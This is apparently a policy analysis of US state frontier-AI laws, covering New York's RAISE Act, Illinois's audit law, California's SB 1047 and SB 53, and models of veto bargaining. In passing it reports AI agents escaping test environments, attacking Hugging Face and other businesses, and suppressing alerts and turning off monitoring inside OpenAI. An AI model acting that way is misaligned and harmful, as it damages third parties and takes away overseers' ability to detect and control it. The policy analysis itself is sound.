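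In December, Hochul crossed out the text of the RAISE Act and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53's, according to Axios's sources in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The same week, Leading the Future, a political group funded to support the AI industry, started running advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. MultiState reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't replace all of it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she treated her proposal as a best offer, legislators couldn't accept it, and the two sides seemed to be at a stalemate.

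The sponsors had a good reason to refuse a copy of SB 53. From January 2026, California's law would make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks online, where New Yorkers could read them too. A copy would have let New York's attorney general enforce the same duties but added little else. California had in effect improved New York's status quo, so the legislature would lose less from a veto than it would have in June.

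Hochul made some concessions and signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Unlike Newsom's veto message, hers came with an agreed text, so it was clear what would satisfy her.

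| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's proposal | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with high computing costs | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
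| Oversight | Existing state bodies | Existing state bodies | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Unreasonably risky models | Release banned | No ban | No ban |

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office that was not in the June bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the chapter amendment, requires large developers to pay the office's costs and disclose their owners to it. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach it.

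The 72-hour deadline will get New York faster reports, but it is a limited victory because the final law covers fewer incidents than the earlier draft. That draft would have required a developer to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of its controls, whenever this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The final law adopted SB 53's much narrower list, most of which applies only if somebody has been hurt. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI could make the same argument under New York's law that it had in California, that it didn't have to report the attack.

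The sponsors also lost the test based on computing costs. City & State points out that many AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little, and that the original test would have covered more foreign companies, including Chinese ones. On the most important points, the law ended up closer to Hochul's proposal than to the June bill, as the model predicts when the governor is prepared to veto the bill the legislature passed. But she did not get everything she proposed, so she probably wanted to avoid a veto too.

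Legislators passed the amendment as promised. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), it cleared the Senate on 28 January by 58 to 1, the same margin as the much tougher bill in June, and the Assembly on 11 March. The two Senate votes show how little a roll call can reveal about what legislators want. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, which repealed and replaced the whole article she had signed in December. Berman and Oberfield had expected the original to become enforceable 90 days after her signature, in mid-March, so the tougher version may technically have been in force for about a week.

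### Had SB 53 become the obvious compromise?

When many deals would be better than no deal, negotiators often settle on one that stands out, which economists call a focal point. A law already in force in another state is a natural candidate. It gives both sides a finished text, and neither has to explain why it chose one number over another.

The best evidence that New York's governor used SB 53 as a model is a change that made the state's law stricter. The June bill covered harm to 100 or more people, but the final law covers harm to more than 50, as SB 53 does. A governor who only wanted to weaken the bill would have had no reason to lower that number. New York also copied California's $500 million revenue threshold, its list of ten topics for a safety framework, and its finding about due care.

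Industry lobbying could also explain most of this. A company that already follows SB 53 can comply with a copy at little extra cost, so a copy was the cheapest law for such a company that New York could have passed. Hochul gave a different reason in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, praising the law for "creating a unified benchmark" with California. The change from 100 people to 50 suggests that the negotiators took California's text as a package, but it doesn't show why they wanted it.

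Illinois is a useful comparison because its legislators were not answering a governor's rewrite. They could have started with any text, and they also started with California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* went back to the word "approaches", which New York had changed to "handles". It took New York's 72-hour deadline and its requirement that developers disclose their owners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, and DLA Piper (2026) calls the result an "emerging de facto national standard". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill also follows it closely.

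So SB 53 had become the usual starting point for negotiations, but states still changed its terms. New York left out SB 53's whistleblower protections, though most of the other important changes in New York and Illinois made the law stricter. Bores said the negotiations had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Illinois's changes soon supported that claim better than New York's had.

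### Why Illinois passed the audits that California dropped

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315. It passed the Senate by 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. After the House vote, Pritzker promised to sign the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He signed it on 6 July.

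From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

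Much of this wording, which became law in Illinois, closely matches the audit clause that New York's legislators wrote into the early draft of the RAISE Act and then dropped.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that it was the first AI lab to do so. TechNet objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the auditing profession the law describes doesn't exist yet.

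Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, but that delay can't explain why they were acceptable, because California's legislators dropped audits that would not have started until 2030. A lack of opposition can't explain it either, because TechNet opposed both bills.

There are several better explanations for companies' support of the Illinois bill. By 2026, California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so the main new cost in Illinois was paying someone to check that they did. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company would prefer federal rules but saw a role for the three states in "advancing aligned frameworks". Companies that had feared conflicting state rules had a reason to support a bill that used familiar text.

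The audit is also narrow, because it compares a developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote itself. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could do everything in its framework, and an auditor could confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". AI companies had much more to fear from the audits in SB 1047, which would have checked compliance with a law that also imposed a duty of care.

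Pritzker may have wanted a stricter law than Newsom did in 2025. Newsom had worried that California would lose its dominance of the AI industry, a dominance Illinois doesn't have. The date mattered too. Didech cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability, as evidence that the risks were not theoretical. All these explanations predict the same result, so a single law can't show which mattered most.

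The governor may have influenced SB 315 without vetoing it, because the sponsors may have written it with him in mind. But they don't seem to have held back on audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which never became law, and Didech's own *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* had already proposed yearly audits. Other ideas got weaker. The safety-protocol bill would have made developers publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, whereas SB 315 calls for large developers to provide confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

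### What an amendatory veto would have allowed

If Pritzker had disliked the audits, he could have returned the bill with a recommendation to remove them. Article IV, section 9(e) of the Illinois constitution, reproduced in FindLaw's *Constitution of the State of Illinois Art. IV, § 9. Veto Procedure*, lets the governor return a bill with "specific recommendations for change", which is called an amendatory veto. If a majority of the members of each house accept the changes, and the governor certifies that they match his recommendations, the new version becomes law. Legislators can instead enact their original bill with three-fifths of each house. If they do neither, the bill dies, as NPR Illinois (2003) explains.

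In the worked example, an Illinois governor would return a bill at 10 with changes that move it to 4, and the legislature would accept because the alternative is 0. New York's governor can get the same result, but Illinois's governor doesn't have to trust the legislature, because the original bill never becomes law unless legislators override the governor. Legislators also can't accept a different compromise without starting a new bill.

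An amendatory veto can also defeat an override that would have succeeded against an ordinary veto. Suppose the override pivot's ideal point is at 6. If the governor vetoes a bill at 10 outright, the pivot votes to override, because the bill is 4 units away and the old law is 6 away. If the governor instead offers 4, which is only 2 units away, the pivot prefers the governor's version and lets the override fail. The governor then gets 4 instead of 10. SB 315 passed with far more than three-fifths support, but some of its supporters might have accepted a version without audits if Pritzker had offered one.

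*Presidential Conditional Agenda Setting in Latin America* (2011) counts ten Latin American presidents who can similarly propose changes to a bill they have vetoed, and argues that this greatly increases their influence over legislation. In some of these countries, the president has even more power because the president's version takes effect automatically unless the legislature rejects it. People in Illinois have argued for decades about the limits of their governor's power to rewrite bills. The state constitution doesn't specify how much of a bill a governor may change, and *Illinois Issues* (1977) was already discussing whether the legislature or the courts should set guidelines to prevent abuse.

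With this power, Newsom could have returned SB 1047 in September 2024 with the liability provisions crossed out, and the legislature could have accepted the rest by majority vote. In the earlier example with several provisions, the governor would have sent back only the three he liked: safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Those are the main duties SB 53 imposed a year later. But Newsom would have had to write the replacement himself, and at the time he was telling legislators that the state needed better evidence about what the law should contain.

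## Why did provisions dropped after the veto return in 2026?

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, it had no audits, shutdown requirement or state safety standards. Fourteen months later, his administration recommended all three, mostly in stronger forms than in SB 1047. The main reason is probably that AI agents had attacked other companies in the summer of 2026. Newsom was also about to leave office, so his successor would most likely decide whether to sign or veto the recommended laws.

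### Auditors first, audits later

Legislators had started to revive outside assessment before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 had passed the Senate 31 to 7 and had an Assembly hearing on 1 July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June version, under which a new state commission would write two kinds of standards for AI auditors. Auditors would use a minimum standard to test whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced standard to test whether it went well beyond that. The state would designate the most expert auditors as independent verification organizations, which the committee called "super-auditors".

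The commission resembles SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five of its seven members, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI. But it would have less power than the board, because under the June text, failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a company liable.

SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. Newsom signed both bills in September.

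The June version of SB 813 did not require any company to hire an auditor. The final laws apparently didn't either, since Newsom then asked state agencies how to require outside evaluation. California was therefore setting up an auditing profession before requiring any company to use it. Illinois, by contrast, had ordered audits when no such profession existed.

Trade associations for technology companies opposed SB 813, but Anthropic had changed its position. In 2024, it had argued that the state should not enforce detailed standards before any harm occurred. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a power to block unsafe models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

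### The attacks and the September order

The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. CalMatters reports that Anthropic's agents had also left their test environments and attacked outside websites and businesses. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders then endorsed a call from Amodei to slow development.

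On 18 September, Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. He asked how California could:

- require outside safety evaluators at AI companies;
- require independent checks of the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53;
- require a "kill switch";
- make companies report more kinds of incident, including "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

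The order only asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It didn't impose any of these measures.

Newsom had also turned to experts after vetoing SB 1047, but that panel took almost nine months and could choose which policies to discuss. This time he named the policies and allowed two months. Legislators could learn much more from the order about what he wanted than they had from his veto message.

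### What the agencies recommended

The agencies released their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. They had consulted four outside advisers: the technologist Jason Goldman and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the main proposals.

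| Proposal in November 2026 | Nearest provision in SB 1047 | Which goes further? |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies | Each developer wrote its own protocol and had to take reasonable care | The 2026 proposal |
| Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | A yearly audit | The 2026 proposal |
| Companies need verified plans for shutting models down, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency | Developers had to be able to shut down copies they controlled | The 2026 proposal |
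| Companies report more kinds of safety incident | Reports within 72 hours of incidents that raised the risk of critical harm | Unclear until there is a bill |
| The state can cap AI that builds its own successors | None | The 2026 proposal |
| No general duty of care | Reasonable care, enforced by lawsuits | SB 1047 |

The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs a more capable successor without human input. SB 1047 regulated models according to the harm they might do, but did not limit how companies used AI in their own research. The agencies advised against imposing a cap immediately, but wanted the state to have the power to impose one once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe.

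The agencies also proposed counting a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the proposal in a comment included in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The start-up in the earlier example, which had $20 million in revenue and spent $150 million on training, escaped SB 53's main duties but might not escape them under this test. The test is closer to the cost threshold that Newsom criticised in 2024 than to the revenue threshold he accepted in 2025.

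### Did liability return as well?

The proposals have so far left out liability, although it is again an issue in the courts. Newsom's summary of the recommendations contains no duty of reasonable care and no new right to sue after a disaster.

The state would instead have more control before any harm occurred. Officials would set minimum standards, outside evaluators would check whether companies met them, and the state could intervene if they did not. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, named a power to require corrective action as one of the recommendations he liked. This approach is closer to how governments regulate aircraft and medicines than to a law focused on liability or transparency.

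A company could find the November proposals more intrusive than SB 1047, because it could have to satisfy an evaluator at every stage, even if nothing went wrong. SB 1047's duty of care would have let it choose its own precautions and defend them in court if something did go wrong. But a company that satisfied the evaluator and then caused a disaster might pay less than it would have under SB 1047, unless legislators added liability to the bill.

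Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI may partly fill that gap. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. If OpenAI is right, that supports a rule that applies to every company, since a lawsuit against OpenAI can't directly order its competitors to change.

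### Who will hold the veto?

On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for AI safety laws that he expected the legislature to pass within a few months. He said four legislators had drafted bills based on the November recommendations, according to *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. He didn't name the legislators, but Senators Josh Becker and McNerney had both announced proposals. Becker announced his on 20 October, four weeks before the agencies reported, so his original idea can't have come from their recommendations.

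California swore in a new legislature on 7 December, and both senators introduced bills that day. Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five companies developing AI fastest, which Becker did not name. These companies would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they used for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would also limit the share of computing power a company could use for self-improving AI, and make it wait before using a new model to train others.

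It isn't clear when those limits would start. In its first article, The San Francisco Focal described them as ordinary duties that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust every quarter. A day later, its *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described a power the office could use only after finding that AI was advancing dangerously fast. The first version is considerably stricter than the second, which is close to what the agencies recommended.

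McNerney proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI, which goes further than the agencies' standby cap. His separate measure would require continuous oversight by outside evaluators. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the day's package would also cover safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

Newsom will probably not have to decide on any of these bills. California's constitution normally prevents legislators from acting on a regular-session bill until the 31st day after its introduction. A bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until 7 January, three days after Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Three-quarters of a chamber's members can waive the rule, but the bill would still need to pass both chambers.

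The rule doesn't apply in a special session, which the governor can call on a particular subject. Newsom suggested one in September, and on 1 December he still called it the ideal way to pass the bills, partly because the laws could take effect sooner. But according to Lost Coast Outpost, Becerra was more likely to call one, since the new legislature was about to be sworn in. Whether Newsom calls a special session in December therefore largely determines which governor the bills' authors have to satisfy.

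Becerra has said that California does not yet have the strongest frontier AI law and that this "begins to change in January". He called the November report a starting point and promised to work quickly with legislators on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not list liability or a cap on self-improvement.

### Objections to the new proposals

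Some critics want more. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign website, argues that the cap should start immediately, because AI develops faster than governments act and the danger may not be clear until it is too late. The agencies' approach has an advantage, since an early cap could stop useful research before anyone knew which kinds were dangerous. But a standby power works only if the state notices the danger in time. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If a company can't reliably see what its own agents are doing, it may not be able to tell the state when a cap is needed.

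The emergency shutdown power has a similar weakness. The state couldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack in its first hours by ordering OpenAI to shut down its agents, because OpenAI says it didn't know they had escaped. The power would have been more useful if an outside evaluator had been watching the tests, so the shutdown and oversight proposals are stronger together. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI had expected the shutdown proposal to be "kind of silly", but was pleasantly surprised by the detail on how such a power should work. Newsom's office chose which comments to publish, so the favourable reaction is weak evidence of wide support for the plan.

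Bullock also noted that the agencies had left it to the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators. That decision could determine whether the oversight works, because an evaluator who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to judge it leniently. Having the state choose the evaluator may require public money. Becker said he was still working out the cost of the evaluations in his bill.

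California's plan partly addresses TechNet's complaint that auditors in Illinois would have no national standards to apply, because California would write standards first. It doesn't address the objections of a company that thinks the standards themselves are wrong. Any baseline standard will also need frequent revision as the technology changes, and the June version of SB 813 called for a review at least once a year.

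Newsom's old worry about driving away the industry hasn't disappeared. His government operations secretary, Nick Maduros, said safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin", but that doesn't address what would happen if companies moved their research to another state. Bonta argued that California has a special responsibility because the industry is there, and told reporters he wasn't counting on Congress to act. President Trump wants faster AI development to compete with China and, CalMatters reports, has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

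### What changed, according to the models?

Suppose SB 53 moved California's law from 0 to 3 on the scale in the earlier examples. A governor with an ideal point at 4 would now reject anything above 5. If the November recommendations are at 8, they are well outside that governor's acceptance set, so at least one thing in the model must have changed.

| What changed | In the example | Prediction for the next bill |
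|---|---|---|
| Newsom's ideal point | It moved from 4 to 8 | With Newsom as governor, the legislature could pass its favourite bill, at 10 |
| The effect of the existing law | It fell from 3 to 0 | A governor still at 4 would sign a bill up to 8 |
| Newsom's audience | He wants to please voters who prefer a law at 8 | The next bill may be weaker than he recommended |
| The governor | Becerra's ideal point is unknown | The legislature must choose between a safe bill and a gamble |

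A change of mind would fit Newsom's veto message. In 2024, he asked for evidence of how AI systems were developing, and the attacks provided some. It would also explain why he recommended strict measures instead of waiting for legislators to send him a bill. With an ideal point at 8, he would accept any bill up to 13, and should keep supporting strict rules even if the attacks stopped.

The second explanation doesn't require Newsom to have changed his mind. A law can become less effective even if its text stays the same, and SB 53 did not require a report of the summer's best-known attack. If the law now protected Californians no better than a law at 0 had in 2025, a governor at 4 would sign a bill at 8, though he would prefer one at 4. But that doesn't explain why Newsom's administration itself recommended the strict version. The recommendation makes sense if he wanted as much protection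 as before and thought it now took a much stricter law to provide it. If so, his support could weaken once companies contained their agents reliably, or if Congress passed an adequate law.

Political incentives could produce the same recommendations. In the earlier model, a governor puts a weight of λ on policy and 1 − λ on reputation. Suppose the law is at 3, Newsom's ideal point is still at 4, and voters want a law at 8. They believe his ideal point is 4 units from theirs, but either signing or recommending a law at 8 would persuade them that it is only 2 units away.

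1. Signing the law would move policy from 1 unit away from his ideal point to 4 units away, a loss of 3. He would sign only if 3λ < 2(1 − λ), which means a λ below 0.4.
2. Recommending the law to a successor might raise its chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. The expected loss is then 0.3, so he would recommend it whenever 0.3λ < 2(1 − λ), or λ is below about 0.87.

If λ is between those two values, Newsom would recommend a law that he would have vetoed. This is more plausible because he seemed to be addressing a national audience. He attacked Trump by name when he announced the recommendations, and the next day his office published praise from "leaders from across the country". But he also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, and he raised the idea of a special session, in which he would have to decide on the stricter bills himself. Calling that session would be much better evidence that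 he wants those bills to become law.

It matters which explanation is right because Newsom is leaving. His opinions and audience will no longer shape the governor's decisions, but Becerra will inherit the gaps in SB 53. Becerra supports most of the same measures, which is some evidence that the existing law has become harder for any governor to defend, though a governor-elect also has reasons to please worried voters.

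For legislators, Becerra is closer to the unknown governor in the earlier examples than Newsom was in 2025. Suppose the law is at 3 and the legislature wants 10. An accommodating Becerra with an ideal point at 7 would sign a bill at 10, but a recalcitrant one with an ideal point at 5 would sign nothing above 7. Either type would sign a bill at 7, which gives the legislature a utility of −3. A bill at 10 gives it 0 if he signs and −7 if he vetoes. With only one chance, the legislature should gamble on 10 if it thinks the probability that he is recalcitrant is below three sevenths, or about 43 percent.

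Becerra's public promises make some provisions less likely to be vetoed than others. He would embarrass himself by vetoing a bill that contained only the four things he asked for, but he has made no such promise about capping self-improvement. Putting the cap in the same bill as the standards would therefore risk losing both. Becker and McNerney have avoided that risk for now by introducing separate bills, so Becerra could sign one and veto another.

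Separate bills have a disadvantage for the legislature, because they give the governor something like the power to strike individual provisions. A governor who mildly dislikes a cap might accept it in a bill he otherwise wants, but would veto it on its own. Legislators could still combine their bills later in the session, once they have a better idea of what Becerra will sign.

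## How much of the change did the veto cause?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is probably the main reason SB 53 never had a duty of care, but it is a weaker explanation for the cuts legislators made later. Even without the veto, Wiener might have written a mild bill in 2025, because he would still have needed Newsom's signature. The common claim that the veto turned a liability-focused bill into a transparency-focused one therefore confuses the effect of Newsom's power to veto bills with the effect of his using it in September 2024.

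### Two ways to imagine 2024 without the veto

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Wiener would have had little reason to introduce SB 53. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years", roughly the gap between the veto and the proposals of November 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode said California could have started setting up mandatory audits.

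Both assume that SB 1047 would have stayed strong if signed, but Colorado's experience suggests it might not have. Discussing the two California bills with Wiener on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in October 2025, law scholar Kevin Frazier pointed out that Colorado had repeatedly delayed its AI law, SB 205, because of "basically a complete breakdown" over how to put it into effect (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). AI companies would have had the same reason to ask California for a delay. Newsom could also have softened SB 1047 through his appointees, who would have held a majority on the Board of Frontier Models. A signed SB 1047 might therefore have ended up closer to SB 53 than the two texts suggest.

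If SB 1047 had stalled in committee in August 2024, the existing law would have been the same as it was after the veto, and Wiener would already have been through most of the fight with the industry. The effect of the veto is therefore the difference between SB 53 and the bill he would have introduced in 2025 in that case. He would probably have proposed a duty of care again, since he still defends SB 1047 and told Mission Local that its critics were wrong.

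### Liability disappeared first

Wiener's account supports the usual story. He said in the podcast that SB 1047 was a liability law, that this "didn't fly", and that SB 53 was therefore a transparency law.

The dates also support him. The text he added in February 2025 already left out liability. The panel published its draft report in March, and Congress took up a ban on state AI laws later that spring, so neither can have caused the omission. But Wiener had not settled on the bill's final contents. Before the panel reported, he told KQED that he could not wait until the summer to introduce a bill but might include "some or all" of the panel's recommendations. He could still have added a duty of care if the panel had called for one.

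The cuts of August and September 2025 are harder to attribute, because by then several other causes were at work.

### Lobbying, with and without a governor

The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure".

Lobbying alone did not remove liability from SB 1047, however. Wiener softened the bill in response to companies' objections, but both chambers still passed it with a duty of care and provisions for lawsuits. The companies then had to persuade only Newsom. If they did, lobbying worked through the veto and is not really a competing explanation.

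Industry pressure is a stronger rival explanation for the late cuts to SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if whistleblower protection covered too many people. Legislators then narrowed the protection to a small group of employees. But Newsom may have influenced these cuts as well, since a single concession could have satisfied both him and the companies. Two days before the Appropriations Committee released the bill, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) described Wiener as negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry while trying to win over the governor.

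### Was the panel an independent influence?

Newsom announced the panel on the day of the veto, so its influence is partly an effect of the veto. But its leaders could have recommended things he didn't want, and to that extent they were an independent cause. Wiener said in the podcast that two of the three leaders had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic. Different leaders might have written more about liability in their report.

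The panel's influence best explains SB 53's rules on disclosure and incident reporting. That influence can't explain why the bill lost its audit requirement, because the panel had favoured outside assessment.

### What Wiener learned from the fight

Wiener expected SB 1047 to be a typical technology bill, with some opposition and negotiation. He had sent drafts to people who later opposed the bill, and some of them never replied. He said the fight was "exceptionally painful" and lost him supporters. In July 2025, he wrote to several AI companies asking how to improve SB 53.

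He would have learned most of this even if SB 1047 had stalled in committee, so those lessons could explain a more cautious second bill without any veto. But he seems to have concluded that liability could not become law, rather than that it was a bad idea, and Newsom's veto had stopped it.

Wiener also said that 2025 was the first year the governor signed all of his bills. He may have become better at anticipating Newsom's objections, but one year is weak evidence.

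### Ambition and voluntary promises

Newsom said in 2025 that he was considering a run for president. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes his signing message for SB 53, which described the law as "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". National ambition could explain that language, but it doesn't clearly predict a veto of SB 1047. Wiener said polls, including some that supporters and opponents ran together, had put support for the bill close to 80 percent. Frazier doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject mean much. If they do, a candidate seeking votes would have signed the bill, while one seeking donors or a pro-business reputation would have vetoed it.

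Wiener also had national ambitions. By early November 2025 he was running for Congress, and in February 2026 he said SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He may have wanted a law that other politicians could copy without having to defend it.

Voluntary safety policies can explain why transparency was easy to agree on, but not why liability disappeared. Fortune (2024) reported a month before the veto that Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made safety commitments to the Biden administration. Legislators knew about those commitments and still passed a liability bill.

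Companies that were keeping their promises also stood to gain from SB 53. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that the law compels disclosure from developers such as xAI, which critics had accused of opaque safety testing. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition would tempt companies to disclose less. Tran also lists Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, among the former opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53.

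### Federal pressure came at the wrong time

In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large spending bill. The panel published its final report while Congress was still considering the ban (GovTech, *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*). At the start of July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Wiener announced his expansion of SB 53 about a week later.

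He may have waited to see whether a state law would be worth passing, but he had also received the panel's report only three weeks earlier. Either would explain the timing of the expansion. The threat from Congress does not explain the later cuts well, because legislators made them after the Senate had rejected the ban. Some federal pressure remained, since Senator Ted Cruz promised to revive the ban and the Trump administration proposed penalising states that regulated AI.

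President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 came more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have shaped that law. The order directed the US attorney general to sue over state AI laws and threatened some states' funding for high-speed internet. It could have influenced New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed eight days later, but the sponsors still got stricter incident reporting than California's.

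Proposals in Congress became more varied in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stopped states from enforcing laws aimed at AI development for three years. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have overridden state laws. A federal law that preempted the states could therefore bring back the kind of liability that Newsom had rejected.

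### What expected preemption does in the model

In the worked example, the existing law is at 0, the governor is at 4 and the legislature is at 10, so the governor will sign any bill up to 8. The effect of a possible federal law depends on whether it would replace state law or only set a minimum.

Suppose there is an even chance that Congress will ban state AI laws. The governor's decision matters only if there is no ban, so the limit stays at 8. But the limit falls if signing the bill also carries a penalty of 1 unit for the governor with or without a ban, perhaps because of lawsuits or lost federal money. A bill at b improves the governor's outcome by 8 − b, but has only an even chance of lasting. The governor signs if 0.5(8 − b) is at least 1, so b can be at most 6. Without the threat of a ban, the same penalty would have lowered the limit only to 7.

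A federal minimum changes the status quo. If there is an even chance of a minimum at 3, a veto leaves the law at either 0 or 3, which is as good for the governor as a guaranteed law at 1.5. The governor will then veto any bill above 6.5.

| What the state expects from Congress | Strictest bill the governor would sign |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| An even chance of a ban on state laws | 8 |
| An even chance of a ban, and signing costs 1 unit | 6 |
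| An even chance of a federal minimum at 3 | 6.5 |
| A certain federal minimum at 3 | 5 |

The possibility of a federal minimum explains the veto of SB 1047 better than the weakness of SB 53. In the veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. He could reasonably have expected some federal protection if he vetoed the bill. A year later, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI, so he had less reason to expect that protection and should have been willing to sign a stricter bill. Only the version in which the governor loses something by signing predicts a weaker bill.

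### Why one pair of bills can't settle it

Suppose a governor vetoes a bill at 8 and signs one at 4 the next year. At least three explanations fit:

- **Learning.** The veto showed legislators that the governor would sign nothing above 4.
- **Anticipation.** Legislators would have discovered the same limit by the second year anyway, for example by talking to the governor's staff.
- **A changed governor.** The governor wanted no new law in the first year but would openly accept one at 4 in the second.

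| Explanation | Would the governor have signed 4 in the first year? | Second bill if the first had stalled in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | 8 |
| Anticipation | Yes | 4 |
| Changed governor | No | 4 |

The veto itself weakened the second bill by 4 units if learning is the right explanation, and not at all under the other two. All three explanations produce the same pair of bills, so readers can't tell from the texts which one is right.

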